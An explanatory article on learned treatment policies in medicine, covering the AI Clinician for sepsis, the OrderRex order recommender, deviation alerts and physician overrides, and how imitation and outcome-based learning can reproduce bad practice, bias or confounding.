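# Learned treatment policies in medicine: deviation alerts, physician override and the copying of bad practice

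## What is a learned clinical policy, and how is a doctor's decision compared with it?

A learned clinical policy is a rule that assigns a treatment to each possible patient condition. Software computes the rule from the records of past patients. Researchers have computed such rules for choosing HIV drugs, adjusting epilepsy medication, taking patients off a ventilator and treating sepsis. A hospital can show the rule's choice to the doctor as a recommendation, or it can let the doctor decide first and send a message only when the decision differs from the rule's choice.

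Either way, the rule comes from ordinary practice, including its mistakes. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) warned in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that AI systems in medicine, when used improperly, "can replicate bad practices rather than improve them". Three of the seven authors had themselves built the best-known treatment policy of this kind.

### Sepsis as a sequence of decisions

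Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by a severe infection. Besides treating the infection, usually with antibiotics, intensive care doctors give fluids through a vein to maintain the patient's fluid balance, and vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that raise blood pressure. They choose and adjust these doses over hours and days, and each dose changes the patient's condition before the next decision. Too much fluid is associated with worse outcomes, and too much vasopressor can be as well.

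Nobody knows the right doses of fluids and vasopressors for sepsis with much confidence. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) lists the questions that decades of research have left open: how much fluid a given patient needs, which patients need a vasopressor and when to start it, how to balance the two, and which targets to aim for. Practice therefore varies a great deal. This variation is bad for patients, but it helps anyone who wants to compute a policy, because the records contain many cases in which doctors treated similar patients differently.

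The terms state, action and reward come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. The *state* is the patient's recorded condition at the moment of a decision, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results and treatment so far. The *action* is the treatment the doctor chooses. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, which someone has to choose. As Gottesman and colleagues point out, researchers can reward getting a patient off the ventilator soon or preventing permanent organ damage, and the two aims may lead to different treatments.

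A *policy* specifies which action to take in each state. Doctors' recorded actions also form a policy, the *clinicians' policy*, which technical papers such as *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) call the behaviour policy. Doctors usually differ in how they treat the same state, so the clinicians' policy gives the percentage who chose each action, such as each dose of a drug.

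### Building the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician is the most prominent sepsis policy, according to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to computed treatment advice. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) describe how they built it in enough detail to follow step by step in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

The team started from MIMIC-III, an open database of 61,532 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. They kept the 17,083 admissions of adults who met the international criteria for sepsis and used 80% of these to compute the policy. They tested it on a second set of 79,073 admissions from 128 other intensive care units across the United States. They excluded patients whose doctors had judged treatment futile and withdrawn it, because those doctors were no longer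 aiming at survival and their choices would have put spurious actions into the policy. The team had to identify these patients indirectly, as those who had received vasopressors, stopped receiving them at the end of the data, and died within 24 hours of that point.

**Time steps.** For each patient, the team took up to 72 hours of data around the onset of sepsis and divided them into four-hour steps. Within each step they averaged repeated measurements such as heart rate and added up quantities such as urine output. They filled missing values by carrying the last measurement forward for a limited time, then filled the remaining gaps using data from similar patients. Four hours is a long time in intensive care because a vasopressor raises blood pressure within half an hour, as Ji and colleagues observe. One step can therefore contain several dose adjustments, but the model keeps only the highest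 dose. The team later called the interval "quite coarse" and defended it as a first trade-off between the data available and the ability to follow sudden changes.

**States.** Each step now consisted of 48 variables. A clustering algorithm, which groups similar records together, divided all the steps into 750 groups, and each group became a state. The team added two end states, death and discharge. With more than 1,000 groups, many would have contained too few patients. The drawback of grouping is that two patients in the same group count as identical, however else they differ. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, had already tried using the measurements directly, without fixed groups.

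**Actions.** For each step, the team recorded the total volume of fluid given and the highest vasopressor dose, converting different vasopressors to an equivalent dose of norepinephrine. They divided the doses of each treatment into five levels. Level 1 meant that none was given, and the other four levels split the remaining doses into groups with equal numbers of cases.

| Level | Fluid, millilitres per 4 hours | Vasopressor, micrograms per kilogram per minute |
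|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

Any fluid level can be combined with any vasopressor level, which makes 25 possible actions. These don't include antibiotics, ventilation or anything else a doctor might do; adding them would have required far more data. The boundaries between levels are the quartiles of the doses doctors gave, so the levels reflect doctors' habits. Each suggested dose is the median of its level.

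**Transitions.** The team then counted which states patients moved to after each action. If 40 patients in one state received the same combination of doses, and 10 of them were in a second state four hours later, the estimated probability of that transition is 25%. Repeating the count for every state and action gives a table of probabilities that models how patients respond to treatment. The table assumes the Markov property, a strong simplification under which what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the patient got there. The team dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the policy would choose among treatments doctors had given fairly often.

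Each patient's record ended with a reward of +100 if the patient was alive at 90 days and −100 if not, with no rewards before that. The builders chose 90-day survival because, as Komorowski and colleagues argue in their 2019 account, treatment that improves blood pressure or urine output in the short term can worsen survival later. They add that experienced doctors often have to remind junior ones of this.

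**Computation.** With these pieces in place, the value of an action *a* in a state *s* is

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′, s, a) × [R(s′) + γ V(s′)]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. T is the probability of arriving in s′, R is the reward on arrival (zero unless the patient has died or gone home), and V is the value of being in s′ if treatment continues under the policy. The discount factor γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less than early ones. A death eighteen steps (three days) ahead subtracts about 84 points, compared with 100 for a death in the next step.

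This formula is circular because the value of today's action depends on tomorrow's policy. Policy iteration solves this problem. The software starts with a random policy and calculates the value of every state under it. In each state it then switches to the action with the highest value, recalculates, and repeats until no switch improves the policy. The result is in effect a list of 750 entries, one pair of doses for each state. For a new patient, the software finds the state closest to the patient's current measurements and looks up the doses.

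The team built 500 versions of the model from different samples and groupings and kept the one with the best cautiously estimated performance on held-back patients. They estimated, from old records alone, that this policy would have outperformed the doctors. In 2019, they told critics that the system was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses to patients directly.

### What the comparison with doctors looked like

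Komorowski and colleagues found that patients in the second set of hospitals would have received less fluid and more vasopressor under the policy than doctors gave them. They would have received vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% in practice.

The actual vasopressor dose was very close to the dose the policy suggested 58% of the time, but patients were on vasopressors only 17% of the time, so most of the matches must have been periods when doctors gave none and the policy suggested none. For fluids, whose doses vary more, the match was about 36%. When the vasopressor doses differed, doctors gave less than the policy suggested three times out of four.

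Some of these differences are between decisions based on different information. The records used by the model included laboratory values that had not yet reached the doctor, a limitation the team acknowledged. A doctor who departs from the policy in such a case may have decided sensibly on what was known at the time. Sometimes the doctor has instead seen or heard something about the patient that none of the model's variables capture.

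### Copying doctors or scoring their results

The AI Clinician was built with *offline reinforcement learning*, in which software uses only past records to compute the policy with the highest expected total reward. In *imitation learning*, the software instead learns to predict what clinicians did and repeats it, without taking the patient's outcome into account. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions from the same patients.

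In this example, 100 past patients were in the same state. Doctors gave 70 of them treatment A, and 56 of those survived. The other 30 got treatment B, and 27 survived. The table uses the AI Clinician's scores of +100 for survival and −100 for death.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 70 | 30 |
| Survivors | 56 | 27 |
| Survival rate | 80% | 90% |
| Share of doctors' choices, which imitation predicts | 70% | 30% |
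| Average reward, which an outcome-based rule compares | +60 | +80 |
| Does a doctor who picks this deviate from imitation? | No | Yes |
| Does a doctor who picks this deviate from the outcome-based rule? | Yes | No |

A rule that imitates doctors recommends A because most doctors chose it. A naive rule based on outcomes recommends B because patients given B survived more often. A doctor who now picks A deviates only from the second rule. A deviation is always from a particular rule, and its meaning depends on how that rule was made. An alert based on imitation means that most doctors did something else in this situation. An alert based on outcomes means that patients who got the other treatment did better. That claim is weaker than it sounds, since doctors may have given B to patients who were less ill to begin with.

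Offline reinforcement learning extends the naive rule to a sequence of decisions. It values a treatment by the states that tend to follow it and the best actions available in those states, so a dose that looks unhelpful over four hours can still score higher than the alternatives over three days. The method is appealing because software that copies doctors can at best match usual practice, whereas Komorowski and colleagues stress that reinforcement learning can infer good decisions from records of mostly suboptimal ones.

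In practice the two methods overlap. The AI Clinician's developers left out rare transitions, which confined it to treatments that doctors had already used and so made it partly imitative. Komorowski and colleagues reported in 2019 that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the clinicians' choices matched the action the policy preferred. In the other 237 states, just under a third, 5% or fewer matched.

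Ji and colleagues rebuilt the model from the published code, which uses 47 variables instead of the 48 in the published description, and a window of 80 hours instead of 72. They found 15 states in which doctors had taken the policy's preferred action at most 1% of the time. One of these states appeared 632 times in the training data, with mostly normal measurements apart from a mildly raised white blood cell count. The most common action, which doctors took 161 times, was to give no vasopressor and 30 millilitres of fluid, about enough to keep the line into the vein open. The policy's preferred action was 848 millilitres of fluid with a moderate dose of vasopressor, which doctors had given 6 times.

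The researchers then read the notes of a patient who had passed through this state. She had come to intensive care after heart bypass surgery and was recovering well. Her doctors had already reduced or stopped both treatments, and later used diuretics to remove fluid gently. Following the policy would have meant starting both again, which would likely have increased her risk of fluid on the lungs. She went home in good condition on the fifth day after the operation.

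Her doctors' decision deviated from the learned policy and, judging by the notes, the doctors were right. Imitation is less straightforward here than the 100-patient table suggests, because the most common action accounted for only a quarter of the 632 decisions. Software that treated every other choice as a departure from normal practice would have flagged three-quarters of the decisions.

### Programs that commented on the doctor's plan

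Comparing a doctor's decision with a computed standard is an older practice than using learned policies. In the early 1980s Perry Miller built ATTENDING, a program that commented on an anaesthetist's plan for managing a patient before the operation. Miller argued in *ATTENDING* that other medical programs of the time in effect tried to tell the physician what to do. He expected criticism of the physician's own plan to be more acceptable and to avoid some social and legal trouble. Miller (1983) explains in *Medical Plan-Analysis* that the comments centred on risks and the trade-offs between them. Even a reasonable plan could carry a risk worth discussing. He was using the system experimentally to teach anaesthesia residents.

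ONCOCIN, developed at Stanford, advised doctors on chemotherapy under formal treatment protocols. It originally issued its own plan. Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe adapted it so that the doctor could propose a plan first and the program would comment on where this differed from its own, which is very close to a deviation alert.

Such programs became known as critiquing systems. *Critiquing*, a dissertation proposal on decision support in emergencies, defines the approach as one in which the system "evaluates and reacts to a solution proposed by the user" and does not present its own. Some recent ones use written guidelines as the standard. *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules* (2010) presents the ASTI 3 module, which checks prescriptions against five guidelines on cardiovascular risk and generates a text explaining why a doctor should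 not prescribe a given drug. *Design of a bi-directional methodology for automated assessment of compliance* (2024) describes DiscovErr, which does a similar job for diabetes care. Two diabetes experts both judged 89% of its comments important. The evaluation tested only whether the experts agreed about the comments, not whether they agreed with each other on the best treatment.

A learned policy can replace the guideline in this arrangement, but the doctor then gets a different sort of reason. A guideline-based comment can be traced to a written sentence that the doctor can dispute, whereas the reason for the AI Clinician's choice is a difference between two expected rewards. Komorowski and colleagues analysed which measurements mattered most to the policy overall, but conceded that this does not explain the choice for an individual patient.

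### Deviations, alerts and overrides

A *deviation* is a difference between the clinician's action and the one the learned policy recommends or predicts. A *deviation alert* is a message that software sends to the clinician about a deviation. An *override* is the clinician's decision to go ahead despite an alert or recommendation. A deviation can occur without an alert or an override. For example, doctors in the old records often deviated from the AI Clinician, but they could not have overridden it because it did not exist when they made their decisions.

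Harm can arise in three ways. The rule may be bad, as it appears to have been for the bypass patient, so that an accurate deviation alert flags a good decision by the doctor. Even if the rule is sound, the alerts may be badly chosen. Software that sent a message whenever the fluid dose differed from the AI Clinician's would have done so in nearly two out of three four-hour periods, and many of those differences would have been too small or too uncertain to act on. Finally, the doctor may respond badly, either by following wrong advice or by dismissing a correct warning.

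A doctor's good decision can hide a fault in the rule behind an alert. If the bypass patient's doctors had received an alert based on the bad rule and overridden it, she would still have gone home. A hospital that only counted overrides would not have distinguished theirs from the dismissal of a sound warning.

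## If a system learns what doctors usually do, does it learn good practice?

OrderRex is a program that suggests what to order next as a hospital doctor enters orders for drugs, blood tests, scans or consultations into a patient's electronic record. Jonathan Chen, a physician and researcher at Stanford, modelled it on the shopping website feature that shows what other customers bought along with an item. OrderRex uses a simple form of imitation learning. It counts what doctors ordered for similar patients and lists the usual orders first.

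In *OrderRex*, Chen, Podchiyska and Altman (2015) built the first version from one year of hospital records covering more than 18,000 patients. They acknowledged that common behaviour is not always correct, and that someone would still have to distinguish common practice from correct practice.

### From records to a ranked list

In *Dynamically Evolving Clinical Practices and Implications for Predicting Medical Decisions*, Chen, Goldstein and colleagues applied the method to a larger set of Stanford records, with more than 74,000 patients and 11 million entries. They treated each record as a timeline of items (diagnoses, test results or orders) and dropped every item that appeared fewer than 256 times. This removed almost 90% of the 27,000 distinct items but only 5% of the entries, because a small number of items make up most of hospital care. They also left out routine orders, such as regular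 meals and checks of vital signs, which left 1,270 orders as candidates for the list.

For every pair of items, the software counts the patients who had both within 24 hours. The time window matters because two antibiotics ordered in the same hour probably belong to one plan, while orders several days apart may be unrelated.

The counts show how strongly an order goes with a diagnosis. Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 patients, of whom 500 came in with pneumonia:

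| | Azithromycin (an antibiotic) | Blood count |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia patients who got it | 300 of 500 (60%) | 450 of 500 (90%) |
| Other patients who got it | 400 of 9,500 (4%) | 8,550 of 9,500 (90%) |
| Odds ratio | 34 | 1 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of an order in the two groups, which for azithromycin are 300 to 200 and 400 to 9,100. If OrderRex ranks orders by the percentage of pneumonia patients who got them, the blood count comes first, although doctors order one for nearly everybody. It can also rank orders by how unlikely their association with pneumonia is to be chance, keeping only those with odds ratios above 1. Azithromycin then comes first and the blood count disappears. The version Stanford later tested on doctors showed both lists, with ten orders in each. Every order the doctor entered became part of the next search, so the lists kept changing.

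### What the accuracy figures measure

Chen's team tested the method on about 26,000 hospital admissions from 2013. The software took the items from the first four hours of each admission, produced a ranked list of suggested orders, and compared it with what the doctors ordered over the next 24 hours. With counts from 2012, doctors went on to place 37% of the top ten suggestions. The area under the curve was 0.92, meaning that an order the doctor placed ranked above one the doctor did not place 92% of the time.

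These results are good compared with order sets, the checklists that hospital committees write for situations such as an admission for pneumonia. In *Predicting inpatient clinical order patterns with probabilistic topic models*, a follow-up from the same group, 24% of the software's suggestions matched real orders, compared with 16% for order sets. *ClinicNet* (Wang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) replaced the counts with a neural network. When the network and the order sets each captured nearly half of the doctors' orders, 32% of the network's suggestions matched real orders, compared with 15% for order sets.

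All these tests, however, count a recommendation as correct if it matches what the doctor ordered. If every doctor in a hospital prescribed antibiotics for the common cold, a viral infection that antibiotics can't treat, a recommender would score higher by suggesting them than by leaving them out, even though leaving them out is better advice. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a system has learned good practice or bad. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method "may not fit if historical clinical ordering practices are incorrect", and they want hospitals to keep the committees' order sets for that reason.

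A model can also look knowledgeable because its inputs reflect the doctor's own judgement. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* reports models trained on billing and other administrative data from 42.9 million admissions, with no laboratory results or vital signs. Using the charges from the first day, these models predicted deaths in hospital about as well as published models with access to full records. The charges show what doctors ordered, and doctors order different things for patients they are worried about. OrderRex has a similar advantage because it starts from the doctor's first orders and in effect completes the doctor's plan. If the doctor has mistaken a blood clot in the lung for a flare-up of chronic lung disease, the first orders will be for the flare-up, and OrderRex will tend to suggest more orders for it.

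### Wisdom of the crowd or tyranny of the mob

Chen and Altman (2015) raise this problem in the subtitle of *Data-Mining Electronic Medical Records for Clinical Order Recommendations*: "Wisdom of the Crowd or Tyranny ..."

The argument for learning from what most doctors do rests on a calculation by the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. If each doctor independently makes the right choice between two treatments 60% of the time, the majority of 101 doctors is right about 98% of the time, because individual mistakes and odd habits cancel out. *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds can improve guideline compliance of antibiotic prescribers* offers some support for this in medicine. It used survey answers from 787 expert prescribers on how long to give antibiotics. In computer simulations, taking the median answer of three or more prescribers could bring the advice closer to the guidelines.

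Atlas of Science's *OrderRex doctors who ordered this also ordered*, a supportive summary of OrderRex for general readers, compares the system's suggestions with the individual experience a doctor would otherwise rely on. It argues that the experience of thousands of colleagues could improve on that even if it contains mistakes, so whether the suggestions are "correct" may not be the most relevant question.

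But Condorcet's arithmetic also works in reverse. If each doctor is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 doctors is right about 2% of the time. Pooling their decisions makes a shared error look like a firm consensus. Such errors may well be common, since Chen and his co-authors cite estimates that doctors follow evidence-based guidelines between 20% and 80% of the time.

The arithmetic also assumes that the doctors decide independently. *Crowd Intelligence for the Classification of Fractures and Beyond* lists this among the conditions for a wise crowd, along with diversity of opinion and some knowledge behind each opinion. Doctors in one hospital are not very independent, because junior doctors learn from the same seniors and everyone uses the same order sets. Two orders can occur together in thousands of records because a committee once put them on the same checklist, and the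 software would count this as thousands of separate opinions. A recommender in daily use would make the problem worse, because doctors would pick orders from its list and those orders would go into the next round of counts.

Learning what most doctors do can correct the mistakes of individual doctors, but it does little to correct mistakes that most of them make. How much this matters depends on the condition. The usual orders for bacterial meningitis are probably right, because the guidelines are clear and most doctors follow them. For fluid doses in sepsis, the right answer is unknown, so the majority's choice rests on much less evidence.

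### Learning from doctors with low mortality

An obvious way to improve a system that learns from doctors is to train it only on the best ones. Jason Ku Wang, Chen and colleagues tried this with Stanford records from 2010 to 2013. According to Stanford's Scope blog, Chen asked doctors how they would grade one another with a single number, which led to arguments about sicker patients, readmissions and satisfaction. The team chose to compare how many of each doctor's patients died within 30 days with the number a model predicted.

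Of 1,822 clinicians, 397 had clearly fewer deaths than expected and 110 had clearly more. The researchers assembled three groups of patients, matched on recorded characteristics: 1,046 patients of low-mortality clinicians, 1,046 patients of high-mortality clinicians, and 5,230 patients of clinicians in general, whom they called the crowd. They mined order lists from each group for six common admission diagnoses and checked the lists against practice guidelines and, separately, against the orders of patients who had done better than expected.

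| Source of the list | Agreement with guidelines (area under the curve) | Agreement with orders of patients who did better than expected |
|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 0.86–0.91 | 0.91 |
| Low-mortality clinicians | 0.79–0.84 | 0.87 |
| Hospital order sets | 0.65–0.77 | 0.78 |

The crowd's lists did slightly better than those from the low-mortality clinicians, and both did better than the order sets. This is the best evidence in favour of learning from usual practice, because the standard, unusually, included more than what doctors had ordered. For these six diagnoses at this hospital, guidelines recommend most of the common orders.

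The crowd's lists came from five times as many patients as the lists from the doctors with fewer deaths, and larger counts give more stable rankings. The result therefore does not show that the crowd practises better medicine. The researchers describe it as a trade-off between the quality of the examples and their number. The crowd also contained few bad examples, since only 6% of the clinicians were in the high-mortality group.

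It is also unclear whether the grouping picked out the better doctors. Many clinicians treat each hospital patient, and whether a patient dies depends heavily on how ill they were, which the records describe incompletely. Even if the low-mortality clinicians were better, their advantage might not appear in a list of orders. A doctor who recognises sepsis early orders the same antibiotic as a colleague who recognises it two hours later. The small difference between the lists therefore does not show how much the doctors differed in skill. It does suggest that selecting doctors by mortality is a weak way to clean up the records, at least when it means discarding most of the data.

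### Old records and outdated practice

More data does not always improve predictions, however. Chen's team built one version of the recommender from 2009 records and another from 2012 records, then used both to predict orders in 2013. The share of the top ten suggestions that matched doctors' orders was 30% with the older records and 37% with the newer ones. Weighted recall, the share of doctors' orders that the ten suggestions covered, with rare orders counting for more, rose from 2.4% to 13%. Using all the records from 2009 to 2012 was no better than using 2012 alone. In a later analysis, the group estimated that the data's relevance had a half-life of about four months. If the decline is steady, a year-old record is about an eighth as useful as a new one for predicting what doctors will do next.

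How much the lists changed between 2009 and 2012 depended on the reason for admission. The researchers compared them using a score that runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical) and gives more weight to the top of the list. Chemotherapy, which follows fixed protocols, scored 0.67, while pneumonia scored 0.35. In 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, the pneumonia list had included isolation, tests for viruses and the flu drug oseltamivir. By 2012, several antibiotics had replaced these near the top. A hospital still using the 2009 list in 2012 would have been recommending care meant for a pandemic that had ended.

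Joint pain scored 0.29, but it is harder to say whether practice had improved in this case. The 2009 list contained tests for the cause of arthritis, including joint fluid analysis. The 2012 list gave more prominence to hydromorphone, a strong opioid, and to the laxatives that patients on opioids need. Chen and his co-authors suspect that medical teams had taken over some of these patients from surgical teams. A recommender trained on 2012 data would predict hydromorphone orders more accurately, whether or not the patients should have been getting the drug.

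Regular retraining therefore keeps the software up to date with what doctors do, but it doesn't help when most doctors are behind the evidence. If a trial shows that an old drug is useless and most doctors keep prescribing it, the drug stays on the list. An alert based on imitation would then go to the first doctors who stop prescribing it, because their choice is unusual. A very short window also has a drawback, since a few months of records may include too few patients with an uncommon disease to show how doctors usually treat it.

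### Forty-three physicians and five simulated patients

The studies described so far compared lists with records or guidelines. Kumar, Aikens and colleagues (2020) tested the recommender with doctors in *OrderRex clinical user testing*. They gave each of 43 physicians at one institution, 24 of them still in training, the same five simulated emergencies: an unstable abnormal heart rhythm, fever after chemotherapy, bleeding from veins in the oesophagus, bacterial meningitis and a blood clot in the lung. The simulated patients got better or worse depending on what the doctor ordered.

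For each physician, the researchers randomly chose three cases in which OrderRex was available and two in which it was not. Every case had the usual search box and order sets. A panel of four physicians scored each order from −10 (very inappropriate) to +10 (very appropriate). They first scored independently, with only moderate agreement, and then discussed their differences until they reached a consensus. All four, including Chen, were among the paper's authors.

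| | Without OrderRex | With OrderRex | Estimated effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score per order | 6.5 | 6.0 | −0.11 points (about −0.4 to +0.2) |
| Median orders per case | 15 | 16 | 9% more (1% to 17% more) |
| Median neutral or harmful orders | 2 | 3 | 1% fewer (19% fewer to 22% more) |
| Median mouse clicks | 56 | 49 | 10% fewer (1% to 17% fewer) |

The estimated effects come from a statistical model that allows for differences between physicians and cases, so they don't always follow the raw medians. Doctors used the suggestions in 127 of the 129 cases where they had them, and more than nine in ten said the system would be useful in their work. They clicked less but did not finish sooner. Their orders were about as appropriate as before, but they placed slightly more of them, which could add up to a considerable cost across a hospital.

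Kumar and colleagues worry that such a system could steer doctors towards "common, but not necessarily good" practices. They report no significant deterioration, but the experiment had little chance of detecting any. In the final scoring, no order in the chemotherapy case had a negative score, and only one did in the blood clot case. The researchers therefore analysed harmful and neutral orders together.

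The cases were also ones in which most doctors already knew what to do. The patient with the unstable heart rhythm needed an electric shock to restore the normal rhythm, and every physician ordered it. Drugs that slow the heart, such as metoprolol, would have made this patient worse, but a list of common orders for the rhythm could easily include them because they are ordinary treatment for stable patients. Physicians who are sure that the patient needs a shock will ignore such a suggestion. The experiment doesn't show what they would do when they are unsure, which is when they would most want the list.

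The recommender in the test used records only up to 2014, although the sessions took place in 2018 and 2019. Doctors accepted suggestions based on data that was old by the group's own findings. Their willingness to use the list reflects its convenience as much as its quality.

### How unequal care enters the rule

Averages over all patients can also hide that doctors treat some groups worse than others. The best-known example of software copying an inequality is a program that chose patients for extra help, not a treatment policy. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied software that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs. The software predicted each patient's cost and used it as a measure of need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white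 patients, because Black patients had less access to care. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software may have predicted cost quite accurately, but the error was using cost as a proxy for need. An order recommender similarly uses what doctors ordered as a proxy for what patients needed.

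Suppose 1,000 patients arrive with equally severe pain. Doctors give a strong painkiller to 60% of the 900 patients in one group and to 40% of the 100 patients in another, for no medical reason. A recommender that uses the patient's group as an input will rank the painkiller lower for the second group, and the order may drop off the list. This is plausible, since ClinicNet's inputs included race and sex. If the developers remove the group from the data, the software learns one overall rate of 58% and ranks the painkiller equally for everyone. That helps in this example, but only if nothing else in the record, such as a request for an interpreter, reveals the group.

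The recommender that reproduces the treatment gap is the wrong one to choose, but it scores higher on the usual accuracy test because the gap is present in the doctors' orders it has to predict. Its deviation alerts would also be skewed. They could flag a doctor for giving the painkiller to a patient in the undertreated group, because doctors usually don't give it to such patients.

Combining patient records can also disadvantage small groups, even when doctors treat everyone fairly. In the Stanford records, about 60% of patients were white and 5% were Black. If a condition takes a different course in a small group and calls for different orders, any count that combines the groups will mostly reflect the large group's pattern.

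Obermeyer and colleagues could reduce the bias by having the software predict measures of health instead of cost. Developers of an order recommender can't change what it predicts as easily, because the records don't show what the doctor should have ordered. They can at least compare its suggestions for different groups of patients with the same recorded condition, and ask clinicians whether any difference has a medical reason.

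### The case for imitation

Despite these problems, Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) argue in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* that researchers should try imitation before offline reinforcement learning. In behaviour cloning, the most direct kind of imitation learning, a model learns from recorded cases to predict which treatment the doctor chose.

Their method starts with a decision tree, a series of questions about the patient that ends in a group of similar cases. The software chooses the questions that best predict which treatment doctors gave. For each group, the simplest policy recommends the most common treatment. A looser version allows the *k* most common treatments and lets the doctor choose among them. In long-term illnesses, most patients stay on the treatment they already have, and this pattern can dominate a single tree. The researchers therefore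 use one tree to predict whether the doctor will change the treatment and another to predict the new one.

Matsson and colleagues give two main reasons for preferring this approach, the first being that people can read the tree. They contrast it with a 2017 sepsis policy that recommended lower vasopressor doses for severely ill patients than doctors gave. That policy used a neural network, which made it hard to find out why. Being able to read the tree also helps with unequal care, because a clinician can see whether the tree uses race or insurance.

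Second, researchers can test the policy on old records with more confidence, because such tests depend heavily on patients whose doctors did what the policy recommends. If 60% of doctors choose the recommended treatment at each of three independent decisions, about 22% of patients will have received it all three times. If only 5% do, about one patient in 8,000 will have.

Matsson and colleagues applied the method to sepsis and to 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. They estimated that its policies would, on average, do better than current practice in both diseases, but they say they can't guarantee an improvement. The estimates for policies from reinforcement learning varied too widely to be of much use.

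Limiting the policy to common treatments would have avoided the AI Clinician's mistake with the heart bypass patient. The policy recommended a treatment that doctors had hardly ever given to patients in her state, while their most common choice suited her recovery. The limit would probably also have prevented many other mistakes that come from a handful of unusual cases.

Imitation is less safe when the usual treatment is the worse one. In the earlier example of 100 patients, 80% survived on treatment A, which most doctors chose, and 90% survived on treatment B. In total, 83 patients lived. If the treatments caused the difference, only 80 would have lived had everyone received A. A system that copies the majority can therefore do worse than the doctors it learned from, because it removes the minority's good decisions. Some of those decisions may have been exceptions that doctors made for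 reasons the records don't contain.

Matsson and colleagues offer a version that takes results into account. It picks the treatment whose patients did best from among the *k* most common in each group. With *k* set to 2, it would choose B in this example and predict 90 survivors. The policy still can't recommend anything rare, so it keeps much of the protection. But its advantage over plain imitation depends on whether treatment B itself is the reason more of its patients survived.

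## Why does learning from patient outcomes not remove the errors?

Scoring treatments by their results looks like a cure for copying doctors' mistakes, since a bad treatment should show up in the deaths. But the comparison is fair only if the patients who got each treatment were equally ill to begin with. In the earlier example of 100 patients in one state, 80% survived on treatment A and 90% on treatment B. Suppose some of them were much sicker than others, and the doctors could see this at the bedside but nobody recorded it:

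| | Survived on treatment A | Survived on treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 20 of 20 (100%) | 24 of 25 (96%) |
| Severe cases | 36 of 50 (72%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| All patients | 56 of 70 (80%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |

Survival was higher on A among both mild and severe cases. B looks better in the bottom row because 25 of its 30 patients were mild cases, who nearly all survive on either treatment. Only 20 of A's 70 patients were mild. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

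The cause is *confounding by indication*, a false link between treatment and outcome that arises because doctors treat sicker patients differently. The indication is the doctor's reason for choosing a treatment, in this example the severity of the illness, which also affects the patient's chance of survival.

If the record did contain severity, the correction would be simple. There were 45 mild and 55 severe cases, so taking the survival rates at face value gives:

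Everyone on A: 45 × 100% + 55 × 72% = about 85 survivors

Everyone on B: 45 × 96% + 55 × 60% = about 76 survivors

With the doctors' own mixture of treatments, 83 patients lived. The naive outcome-based rule predicts 90 survivors if everyone gets B, but a hospital that followed it would lose about seven patients whom its doctors would have saved. Deviation alerts based on that rule would go to the doctors of all 70 patients on A and would be bad advice for mild and severe cases alike. Imitation, which recommends A because it is common, would give better advice here. Collecting more records would not help, because a million patients in the same proportions would give the same 80% and 90%, with more apparent certainty.

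The AI Clinician is meant to prevent this by sorting patients into 750 states and comparing treatments only among patients in the same state. But these patients are alike only in the recorded variables, and only roughly alike in those. Grouping the data into four-hour steps also hides the order of events. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and the doctor starts a vasopressor ten minutes later, both events can fall into the same step, and the model's data then don't show which came first. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours. Policies with one-hour and two-hour steps did best overall in one of its two training set-ups, but the ranking changed with the set-up and all the estimates came from old records.

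Ji and colleagues explain that if doctors treat sick patients aggressively and these patients still die more often than healthy ones, software that can't distinguish the two groups can learn a policy of never treating. Some sepsis policies have linked intensive treatment with death and recommended milder treatment that doctors rarely gave to such patients. A policy of giving no drugs at all has also scored well in tests on old records.

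### Pneumonia patients with asthma

The classic real case involves a model that predicted risk and did not choose treatments. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project at several institutions that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. Another method, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

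In the data, patients with asthma who came in with pneumonia did die less often than other patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account by a member of the project, reports that the doctors thought this was probably because these patients usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. The doctors also thought that people with asthma pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

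The rule was correct as a forecast of who would die under usual care. But using it to decide whom to admit would have been dangerous, because sending these patients home would have taken away the treatment that kept their risk low.

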